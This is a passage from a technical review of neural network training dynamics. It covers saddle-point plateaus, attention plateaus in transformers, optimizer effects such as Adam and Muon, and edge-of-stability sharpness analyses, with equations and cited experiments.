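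The later stages remain conjecture. Bantzis and colleagues have not proved that gradient descent finds the fastest direction in general, that the near-rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle, or that each later escape adds one more direction. When they trained a six-layer network on MNIST, they saw two saddles. One large singular value appeared in every layer after the first escape, and a second appeared towards the end of training. This pattern matches the conjecture, but it comes from only one small network. The escape law of Rawal and DeWeese does not settle these questions either, because after the first escape the layers that began small are no longer small in every direction that matters.

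### Hidden units that start out alike

In shallow nonlinear networks, a later plateau can occur when a group of hidden units all compute nearly the same thing and has to split. Physicists analysed this case in the 1990s with a teacher-student model. The teacher is a fixed network with M hidden units. The student has K hidden units and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on random inputs, using each example once. In the version called the soft committee machine, every hidden unit has an output weight of 1, so the student computes

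s(x) = Σᵢ g(Jᵢ·x)

where Jᵢ holds the input weights of unit i and g is an S-shaped function. The teacher has the same form, with weight vectors Bₙ.

Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, credit Biehl and Schwarze with starting this line of work. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved the model for any number of hidden units. The solution replaces the weights with overlaps, Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ between student and teacher and Qᵢⱼ = Jᵢ·Jⱼ within the student. With two hidden units in each network, seven overlaps describe the training process, and the equations for them become exact as the number of inputs N grows.

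A random student vector has an overlap of about 1/√N with each teacher vector, so the student units start out nearly alike in how they relate to the teacher. The gradient pushes them all towards the same compromise between the teacher vectors. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) shows that on the plateau, every student unit has roughly the same overlap with every teacher unit. The error then drops sharply as each student unit specialises in one teacher unit.

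Inoue, Park and Okada give the position of the saddle for two units in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*. If the teacher vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, both student vectors lie halfway between them, with Q = ⅓ and R ≈ 0.41. The expected error there, measured as half the squared difference, is 0.012, compared with 0.333 for a network that always outputs zero. Most of the error has therefore gone by the time the plateau begins, and the rest remains because the student units do not yet distinguish between the two teacher units.

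Leaving the saddle means opening an angle λ between the student vectors. If the teacher vectors are at an angle κ, then for small λ and a small learning rate,

λ′ = c₁ λ sin²κ

where c₁ changes little with κ. As in the two-layer chain, growth is exponential and slow to start. It is slower still when the teacher units are alike. Inoue and colleagues found plateau lengths roughly proportional to 1/κ³, so halving the angle makes the plateau about eight times as long.

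Natural gradient descent removes this delay. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the network's output. Separating two nearly identical units hardly changes the output, so the method takes a much larger step in that direction. The equation becomes

λ′ = 2η tan²(κ/2) / λ

and λ² grows at a constant rate, so the angle opens in a finite time however small it was at the start. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed, provided the learning rate was low. However, the method needs the distribution of the inputs and the inverse of a large matrix, and the matrix has no inverse at the saddle itself.

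Vicente and Caticha instead derived the update that reduces the expected error fastest with each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, this update greatly shortened or removed the plateau, mainly by amplifying small differences between units. It also uses the overlaps with the teacher, which are unknown in real problems. Still, both results show that the length of a plateau depends on the update rule as well as the loss.

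Adding more student units doesn't necessarily shorten the plateau. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) studies a student with more units than the teacher. The plateau's height doesn't change with the number of student units, K, but its length is proportional to K because normalising the outputs divides the effective learning rate by K. After the plateau, several student units may share one teacher unit.

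### Lines of critical points and channels to infinity

In *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (2000) explained why such saddles are common. Once a network has been trained until its gradient is zero, a hidden unit with output weight a can be replaced by two copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The new network computes the same function for every γ. Its gradient is still zero, because the slope of the loss with respect to each of a copy's weights is equal to the corresponding slope for the original unit or a multiple of it. One critical point of the smaller network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one.

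Some parts of the line may attract nearby weights. Move the copies' input weights apart, by (1 − γ)δ and −γδ, so that the network's output doesn't change to first order. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the leading change is

½ γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ, where B is the average of a·r·f″(w·x)·xxᵀ

and r is the network's error on input x. If δᵀBδ is positive for every δ, splitting the copies raises the loss when γ is between 0 and 1 and lowers it when γ is outside that range. If it is always negative, the two cases swap. If its sign varies with δ, every point on the line is a saddle, apart from the special cases γ = 0 and γ = 1. Training can therefore settle on an attracting stretch, drift along it because of mini-batch noise, and escape past its end. Mathematicians call such a set a Milnor attractor: it draws in weights from a region of nonzero volume but need not attract everything nearby.

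Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, checked how often this happens. In small networks without offsets, 10% to 30% of random starts ended on an attracting stretch. Adding offsets removed almost all of these stretches. Units that start as exact copies can never separate, because they receive identical updates. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, note that such starts have probability zero. They also cite earlier work in which a certain amount of sampling noise pulled units together and made plateaus worse, so noise doesn't always help training escape.

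Alongside the lines of critical points, Martinelli and colleagues discovered channels in which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Two units' input weights become equal while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. Together the units approximate a derivative. If their input weights differ by 2h along a unit direction d and their output weights are ±A/(2h), then

(A/2h)[f((w + hd)·x) − f((w − hd)·x)] → A(d·x) f′(w·x) as h → 0

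The limit is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate. No single unit of the original network can compute it, so a channel can lead to a good solution.

A channel is easily mistaken for a minimum. As h shrinks, the slope along the channel falls as h³ and the sharpness across it grows as 1/h². Gradient descent therefore stops making progress once the sharpness reaches 2/η, at a value of h proportional to √η. The loss curve then looks as if training has finished, with the weights still finite. In small fully connected networks, a substantial share of training runs from ordinary random starts ended in channels on every regression task tested, and the share was larger when the target function was rough. The final losses of these runs were similar to those at ordinary minima. Only in a toy example has the loss been proved to keep falling as the weights go to infinity,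 and the frequency of channels in large models is unknown.

### How the data change a plateau

Many networks train without a visible plateau, even though plateaus should be common if symmetry between hidden units causes them. Yoshida and Okada (2019), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, investigated whether the data explain this. They kept the 2-hidden-unit network and the kind of teacher the same and took inputs from different data sets. Plateaus were conspicuous with Iris, a small set of flower measurements, but not with MNIST.

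They extended the teacher-student equations to correlated inputs and showed that training depends on the input distribution only through the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. When all the eigenvalues equal μ, lowering μ makes the plateau longer but lower. Its length grows faster than 1/μ, the rate for a linear network. The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST, so a network trained on MNIST may be on a plateau that is too long and too low to notice. Spreading out the eigenvalues also makes plateaus harder to notice.

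These results depend on how one defines a plateau. Yoshida and Okada counted as a plateau any period in which the logarithm of the loss fell at less than half its final rate, which can include periods that look unremarkable on an ordinary plot. The results also depend on preprocessing, because halving every input value divides all the eigenvalues by four.

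## Experiments on plateaus

### The dispute of 2014

In solvable models, saddles cause plateaus. In 2014, two groups studied whether saddles also slow the training of real networks and reached opposite conclusions.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are a bigger obstacle than bad local minima. They started from the result that, in random functions of many variables, the share of directions that curve downward at a point with zero gradient rises with the function's value. Nearly all such points at high loss are therefore saddles. To look for saddles in networks, they used Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue reverses the step, so the method moves towards saddles as well as minima.

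The networks were small, and the MNIST images had only 10 × 10 pixels. On MNIST, 100 searches began near weights from training runs and 100 from random weights. At the points found, the share of downward-curving directions rose steadily with the loss, as predicted. Many eigenvalues were close to zero, so the loss was nearly flat around these points.

Dauphin and colleagues then divided the gradient in each direction by the absolute value of the eigenvalue, which keeps every step pointing downhill. They tried an approximate version on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with seven hidden layers. Mini-batch gradient descent had stalled at an error of 1.0, and the new method reduced the error to 0.57. The improvement doesn't prove that a saddle caused the stall, because the method also takes longer steps in directions that curve gently upward.

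Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, instead measured the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. They tested seven models, including image classifiers and a recurrent language model, and in most of them the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. A convolutional network had one low barrier near the start. A generative model had a second, high-loss minimum on the line, but the training path went well around it. They suspected that uneven curvature and mini-batch noise had slowed training, and found no sign that saddle points had.

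The two measurements are compatible, because measuring the loss along a line shows how high it is at each point but not how long training takes to pass that point. In the two-weight network from the first section, the loss falls all the way along the line from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1), yet gradient descent along that line begins with a plateau. In larger networks, training also leaves the line, so it may meet saddles elsewhere. The searches by Dauphin and colleagues show that saddles exist near the training path, but not that training slows down at them.

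The choice of networks also matters, because Goodfellow and colleagues picked models that did well on benchmarks and acknowledged that these might be the ones that are easy to train.

### What a transformer does during a plateau

More recent experiments examine what a network computes while its loss is flat. Many use transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer moves information between positions in a sequence through attention. For each position, an attention head assigns weights to the available positions and combines their contents using those weights. The table of weights for all positions is called the attention map.

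In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on tasks for which they knew the best attention map. In the main task, the input is 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The first output repeats the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. They trained the model with Adam, using 256 new sequences at every step. The loss barely moved between about step 50 and step 150, then dropped abruptly.

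During the plateau, the network got the first output right but mostly repeated itself elsewhere. The share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 80% within about the first 50 steps. The network's internal vectors for different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly parallel). Neither pattern was present before training.

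The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, partly while the loss was still flat.

Other tasks had different partial solutions. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is a carry of 0 or 1. When rearranging a sequence into a given order, it first produced the right tokens in the wrong order. Copying and reversing a sequence caused only very brief plateaus. In a running-total task, the network used only a few distinct tokens early on, even though the training data never had the same output twice in a row. The repetition therefore isn't simply copied from the data.

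Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention map during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and lowered the peak similarity to about 0.6, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. They also froze the attention weights and input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) at their values from a finished run and retrained everything else from scratch. This removed the plateau, but freezing the finished feed-forward layers, or the embeddings without the attention weights, did not. Learning where to attend was therefore the main bottleneck. These interventions can't be used as a remedy because they require the correct positions or weights from a finished run.

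Gopalani and Hu also tested early checkpoints of larger language models on 100 science questions. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity between internal vectors rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The symptoms therefore occur in real language models, but Gopalani and Hu did not test whether attention causes them there.

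*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test. The researchers studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a number sequence that had begun to repeat. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller ones never did, and the timing varied with the seed. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, which recovered most of the improvement. However, they had selected those heads for their effect on the same prompt. Most checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so a jump that looks sudden could have taken hundreds of steps.

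### Theory compared with real curves

Gopalani and Hu left open why attention is slow to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on a toy model. Its input is T vectors of dimension d, only one of which matters. Attention starts out evenly spread, so the relevant vector gets an attention weight of just 1/T, and the parameters that process it learn slowly. Attention gets no useful gradient until those parameters have begun to fit, after which each speeds up the other's learning.

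In this model, the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the measured length was proportional to T^0.80 d^1.29. Doubling the sequence length T made the plateau about 1.7 times as long, close to the predicted factor of 2, but doubling the dimension d made it about 2.4 times as long rather than the predicted 1.4.

Mainali and Teixeira (2025) solved a different model exactly in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the network's weights. In their model, the input contains N pairs (x, y) with y = Wx, followed by a new x. The matrix W differs between tasks, so the network has to infer it from the pairs. The transformer has one layer and omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into attention weights.

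If the network's weights start out aligned with the eigenvectors of the input covariance, each direction evolves separately. The product a of the two weights for a direction obeys

τa′ = 2a(1 − a/a∞), with τ = 1/(ηPs²)

where P is the number of training tasks, s is the variance of the inputs in that direction and a∞ is the final value of a. This is the same growth law as in the two-weight network, but on a different timescale. Halving s makes the wait roughly four times as long.

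The solution correctly predicts two features of many real curves: progress too small to see followed by a sharp drop, and several drops separated by plateaus. Mainali and Teixeira also looked for signs of staged learning in attention-only transformers with softmax. In models with two or more layers, the effective number of dimensions in the weight matrices dipped around the time in-context learning appeared. The one-layer model, which fails at the task, did not show this pattern. This evidence is correlational, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the link between saddle-to-saddle theory and realistic transformers as not yet fully established.

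The exact solution misses other features. The order of the examples makes no difference in this model, so it doesn't need to find the correct positions, which was the bottleneck for Gopalani and Hu. It makes a single prediction, so it can't reproduce repeated outputs. Its order of learning also depends on the input variances. But Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 16 random bits of equal variance, where each output depended on three of the bits, and the loss still fell in several separate jumps. Each jump they examined corresponded to the network finding the inputs for one output. The order in which it learned the outputs changed with the random seed.

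### What shortens a plateau

**Training on more kinds of task.** Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers to infer functions from examples, using either one type of function or several together. The table gives the average number of training steps before the loss left the plateau.

| Type of function | Alone | Two types | Three types | Six types |
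|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35,600 | 13,800 | 4,800 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic | 17,100 | 9,900 | 5,100 | 2,400 |
| Product of two unknown ±1 inputs | over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 6,600 | 2,300 |
| Product of three unknown ±1 inputs | over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 9,600 | 3,200 |

The total batch size stayed the same, so with six types, each type made up a sixth of the examples. The network therefore left the linear plateau after seeing about 1/110 as many linear examples as when it trained on them alone.

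A shared component may explain the speed-up, because a network that had just left the plateau on one type of function usually learned another type quickly. No such component has been identified. An obvious candidate is the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, but pre-training on a task that an induction head solves did not significantly shorten the other plateaus. As an exception to the main result, mixing in other tasks did not help with a task based on random automata.

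Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers to look up the value that had appeared next to a given key earlier in a sequence. Repeating the relevant key within a sequence shortened the plateau by up to a factor of four, and making some keys more common across sequences shortened it by up to a factor of two. With too much repetition, the network learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, that failed on ordinary test data. These results are compatible with the benefit of diversity that Kim and colleagues found, because they varied the kinds of task, not how often particular tokens appeared within one task.

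**Changing the initial weights.** *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model whose weights start at a small scale ε. The first stage of training lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/ε), and the attention weights stay small throughout. Larger initial weights should therefore shorten this stage, but they don't necessarily give a better model. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) varied an exponent γ, where a larger γ means smaller initial weights. In a network of width d, the layers' combined contribution relative to the input embedding is about d^(1−γ). At a width of 1,000, this ratio is about 32 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.03 for γ = 1.5. Pretraining loss was lowest at γ = 1, but the experiment did not measure the length of a plateau.

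**Changing the optimizer.** Zucchet and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer escaped the plateau up to almost 100 times faster with Adam than with mini-batch gradient descent on the hardest versions of their task. Another optimizer, Muon, makes all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update approximately equal, so weak patterns grow as fast as strong ones.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared a simplified version of the Muon optimizer with gradient descent in linear networks. Gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had calculated. Simplified Muon finishes learning a pattern of strength s in a time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weakest first. It never passes near the saddles that delay gradient descent.

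The faster route sometimes generalized worse. In one experiment, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. Gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted the training data, but only gradient descent produced correct answers for the unseen pairings. On handwritten digits with a misleading extra pixel, which optimizer did better depended on the pixel's brightness. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon can overshoot the solution late in training, for the same reason that it need not slow down near a saddle.

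**Changing the network's size.** The evidence on attention heads is mixed. Baherwani and colleagues found that more heads made learning more efficient on their synthetic tasks. Zucchet and colleagues found that quadrupling the number of heads made the plateau about 25% longer, but they did not retune the learning rate for each size.

### Grokking and the lowest possible loss

In grokking, a network reaches a low training loss early but performs poorly on new data until much later. A training-loss plateau differs because the training loss itself is still high. Gopalani and Hu could not have observed grokking, because they used new data at every step and the network had no fixed training set to memorise.

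Mainali and Teixeira examined a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic. Its test error fell long after its training loss, at about the time the main directions of its weight matrices settled. Their exact solution does not cover this case because it averages over fresh data. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve a linear attention model with a finite training set, so they can track training error and generalization error separately. A plateau in training loss and a delay in generalization can also occur in the same task. With heavy repetition, Zucchet and colleagues sometimes saw test accuracy begin to rise only late in training.

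A loss curve can also be flat because the network can do no better. In the 16-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, the input bits are random, so no network can predict them. Even a perfect network has an average loss of about 0.32 nats per token over the whole sequence, and a network that guesses every bit has about twice that. A curve that is flat at the higher level is on a plateau because the network can still improve, which is no longer possible at the lower level.

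The exact solution of Mainali and Teixeira gives a similar limit. With ten input directions of variance 1 and 100 examples per sequence, the final loss is about 10% of its starting value, and with 1,000 examples it is about 1%. The limit depends on the number of examples in each sequence, so more training can't lower it.

The level of a plateau can sometimes be calculated. Kim and colleagues found that during the plateau, their networks recognised the type of function but did not use the examples that would identify the particular function. On products of two unknown ±1 inputs, the best possible accuracy without that information is about 55%, which is what they measured. For ordinary text, the lowest achievable loss is unknown, so such a calculation can't show whether a flat loss curve will drop again.

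## Curvature measurements: why gradient descent oscillates without diverging

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured what happens when a network's sharpness exceeds 2/η, the value above which gradient descent diverges on a parabola.

### The sharpness climbs to 2/η and stays there

Their main test network has two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and classifies 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They trained it with full-batch gradient descent, so mini-batch noise could not cause any oscillation, and tracked the sharpness throughout.

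The power method can find the largest eigenvalue of a network's Hessian without writing out the matrix, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and rescales the result, which turns the vector towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Backpropagation can compute each product directly, in a few times as long as it takes to compute a gradient.

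At the very small step size η = 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training without reaching the threshold of 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness drops near the end of training because the loss has little curvature once the network classifies its examples by a wide margin. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through the run. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature, with growing amplitude. At first the jumps were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling until it spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the threshold.

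The loss would have kept growing on a parabola, but here it came back down. It then rose and fell over short periods while declining over long ones, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. This regime is called the edge of stability.

The same pattern appeared in eleven small architectures with two loss functions, in a transformer trained on text, and in standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at a different threshold, above 2/η for ordinary momentum and below 2/η for a variant called Nesterov momentum. In another run, the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold, so the step size had been limiting it.

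Staying below the threshold is possible but slow. In one standard network, VGG with batch normalization, the sharpness climbs from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if the steps are small enough to follow gradient flow. To remain stable throughout, the step size would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 it took at η = 0.16.

These results break the assumption of L-smoothness, on which many convergence proofs rest. It says that the sharpness never exceeds some bound ℓ, at least along the path of training. If η is below 2/ℓ, then every step satisfies

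L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L(wₜ)‖²

and the loss falls every time. At the edge of stability no such ℓ exists for the step size in use, and the loss does rise on many steps. Enforcing the assumption doesn't help either. Resetting η to 1/sharpness at every step made the loss fall steadily, but training was slower than with η fixed at the inverse of the initial sharpness.

### Catapults

Training can also begin above the threshold. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that such a run sometimes diverges briefly, then reaches a flatter region where its step size is stable. They called this a catapult. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability may be an endless series of very small catapults.

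The two-weight network from the first section, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², can produce a catapult. With η = 0.15, the threshold is 13.3, and the starting point (4, 0.26) is close to a minimum with a sharpness of about 16. The loss climbs from 0.0008 to 2.5 in 13 steps, then collapses, and the weights settle near (3.10, 0.32), where the sharpness is 9.7. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r², where r = w₁w₂ − 1 is the network's error. Large errors therefore make the two weights more equal, and minima with more equal weights are flatter. If the learning rate is too large, gradient descent diverges instead, as it does from the same starting point at η = 0.3.

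Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) suggest in *Self-Stabilization* that learning-rate warm-up helps avoid divergence, because raising the step size gradually could reduce the sharpness in small, safe stages.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian and colleagues explain why the loss doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. Their explanation requires one more term of the Taylor expansion than is usual in optimization theory.

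Let w be a point where the sharpness S has just reached 2/η, and let u be the top eigenvector there. Suppose the oscillation has carried the weights a distance x along u. The gradient at the new position is

∇L(w + xu) = ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w) + …

The first term is the slope at the centre of the oscillation and produces ordinary progress. The second pulls the weights back towards the centre. If S is above 2/η, this pull is too strong, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude. A quadratic approximation of the loss contains only these two terms.

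The third term comes from the cubic part of the loss. The sharpness is the curvature along u, S = uᵀHu, so if the largest eigenvalue is unique, the gradient of S is the third derivative of the loss with two of its three slots filled by u. A displacement of x along u adds this derivative, multiplied by x²/2, to the gradient of the loss. Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient, so the third term moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S, which is a gradient descent step on the sharpness. As x alternates in sign, the second term largely cancels from one step to the next, but x² stays positive, so the reductions in sharpness add up.

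Let y = S − 2/η be the excess sharpness. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary progress raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Ignoring smaller terms,

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)
y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, x grows exponentially. When x² passes 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and it keeps falling until y is negative and x has shrunk again, at which point the cycle restarts.

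The two effects balance when |x| = √(2α/β) and y = 0, but a run can overshoot this point by a lot. If the oscillation is at 1% of its balanced size when the sharpness crosses 2/η, it grows to about 3.4 times that balanced size in the continuous version of these equations. The oscillation adds roughly x²/η to the loss, so its peak contribution, which appears as a spike on the loss curve, is nearly 12 times the balanced one.

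The loss still declines in the long run because the oscillation is confined to two directions, u and ∇S, and training can still make progress in all the others. Damian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to a path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They compared their full equations with training runs of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, and the predicted loss and sharpness closely matched the measured values. After a few cycles, the runs settled near the balance point.

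An earlier experiment, which Cohen and colleagues describe, supports the causal claim more directly. Jastrzębski and colleagues removed all movement along the top eigenvector from mini-batch training, and the sharpness rose further than usual because the oscillation was no longer helping to limit it.

The theory assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. In real runs, the second and third eigenvalues often reach it too, and the motion then looks much more chaotic. The cubic expansion also wasn't accurate enough in some experiments, especially with logistic loss, for which the researchers needed a more general version of their equations.

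### Central flows: averaging out the oscillation

In their later paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues gave up on following each swing and asked where the weights go on average. The average of x is zero, which removes the second term of the expansion above, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². The averaged weights then follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where one unit of time is one step. To find σ², they don't analyse the oscillation at all. They take from experiments that the sharpness stays at 2/η, and work out which σ² would keep it there. The sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½βσ²), so the only possible value is σ² = 2α/β, the square of the balanced size above.

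The same approach works for several eigenvalues at once. A covariance matrix Σ replaces σ², subject to three conditions: no eigenvalue may rise past 2/η, the oscillation must lie in the directions that have reached 2/η, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix. Only one Σ satisfies all three. If no eigenvalue is at 2/η, Σ is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow.

For a single oscillating direction, the predicted average loss is L(w) + σ²/η. L(w) is the loss at the averaged weights, which never increases along the flow, and σ²/η is the extra loss from bouncing between the walls of a valley. A ragged loss curve can therefore hide steady progress, and averaging the weights or lowering the learning rate late in training should bring the loss close to L(w).

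Cohen and colleagues tested the equation on six architectures, including a vision transformer and a recurrent network, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. The flow it defines usually stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, whereas gradient flow drifted away. It also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillation in each direction, even where individual swings looked erratic.

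It has clear limits:

- The derivation is informal, and the evidence for it is experimental.
- It covers only full-batch training without momentum.
- Simulating it is so expensive that the tests used small networks and data sets.
- It is less accurate with cross-entropy loss, with non-smooth functions such as ReLU, and after very large spikes.
- Its errors grow with the learning rate. At very high rates, some real runs suddenly diverge in mid-training, which the central flow never does.

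The last limit matters most for instability. Because the equation assumes that the sharpness returns to 2/η, it can describe a bounded oscillation but can't predict when an oscillation will diverge.

### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the ordinary sharpness no longer determines whether training is stable. Cohen and colleagues analyse RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Its stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian diag(η/√v)H, where η is the learning rate and v is the running average of squared gradients. Because the rescaling already includes the learning rate, the stability threshold is 2. In full-batch training, the preconditioned sharpness rises to 2 and hovers there.

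Adam's momentum raises the threshold to 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38 for β₁ = 0.9, assuming that v changes slowly. This follows from the momentum formula in the section on divergence, because Adam's average of recent gradients is equivalent to ordinary momentum with a learning rate of (1 − β₁)η.

Preconditioned sharpness can rise even if the Hessian doesn't change, because v shrinks as the gradients get smaller. RMSProp can therefore reach the edge of stability on a parabola, whereas gradient descent can't unless it starts there. Oscillation restores stability both by lowering the curvature, as before, and by producing large gradients, which increase v and shorten the steps.

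In a simplified version of RMSProp with one step size for all weights, the actual step size η/√v averages 2/S at the edge of stability, whatever η is. This is the largest stable value at the current weights. Doubling η lengthens the steps only indirectly, by making the oscillation larger, which steers training towards flatter regions, where 2/S is larger. When Cohen and colleagues removed this steering effect from the flow, training was faster at first but slower in the long run.

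### Mini-batches lower the sharpness

With mini-batches the picture is less tidy. The full-batch sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η, and smaller batches generally keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle there. For a mini-batch B with gradient g_B and Hessian H_B, they define batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

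where E is the average over possible mini-batches. It measures the curvature that a typical step meets, on the loss of the same mini-batch that produced the step. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and another image data set, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size tested.

Mini-batch noise makes the weights wobble even in a flat valley, so a fluctuating loss alone doesn't show that a run has reached this edge. Andreyev and Beneventano separated the two cases by raising the step size or shrinking the batch in the middle of a run. This made the wobble somewhat bigger if batch sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, but set off a catapult if it had. The full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold, so it could not have triggered the catapult. Catapults also occurred without any intervention, when several unusually sharp mini-batches came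 in a row by chance.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability*, by Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), offers a reason why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. They add mini-batch noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. If the gradient noise along the top eigenvector has variance s², each step adds η²s² to the mean square of x. For the sharpness to hold steady, that mean square must still be 2α/β, so the rest of the step has to shrink x slightly. This requires the sharpness to be below 2/η by

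ΔS = ηβs² / (4α)

Because s² is inversely proportional to batch size, the gap should be too. In a small tanh network with a threshold of 200, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. Reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 50 therefore increased the gap relative to the full batch from 0.4 to 17, a factor of about 40, while the formula predicts 20. In a convolutional network, the sharpness was 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. Liao and colleagues tested how the gap varies with batch size, but not the gap's absolute size, which depends heavily on how one measures α.

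Two earlier results don't fit this account well. Andreyev and Beneventano tested several architectures and found no power law relating the gap to batch size. When they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, the sharpness still rose to 2/η. It stayed lower only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes both the gradient and the Hessian from step to step. The formula contains only gradient noise, so it predicts a gap in both cases. The Gaussian noise did not reproduce the full structure of mini-batch noise, so it may have been too weak along the top eigenvector to produce a visible gap. An experiment that matched s² exactly would help settle the question.

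Almost all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers trained without momentum. It is unknown whether batch sharpness plays the same role in language models trained with Adam.

### Two accounts from 2026

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, starts from a function of two consecutive positions x and y, which he calls the edge coupling:

L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η)

Setting its slope with respect to x to zero gives the gradient descent update. Setting both slopes to zero gives the points where training either stands still or jumps forever between two positions. The same function leads to an exact formula for the change in loss. If dₖ is the k-th step and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it, then over K steps

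Σ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K))

The right-hand side can't exceed twice the total possible drop in loss. If the sum of squared step lengths grows without bound while the loss stays bounded, the average curvature, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. This result uses no Taylor approximation and holds for any starting point.

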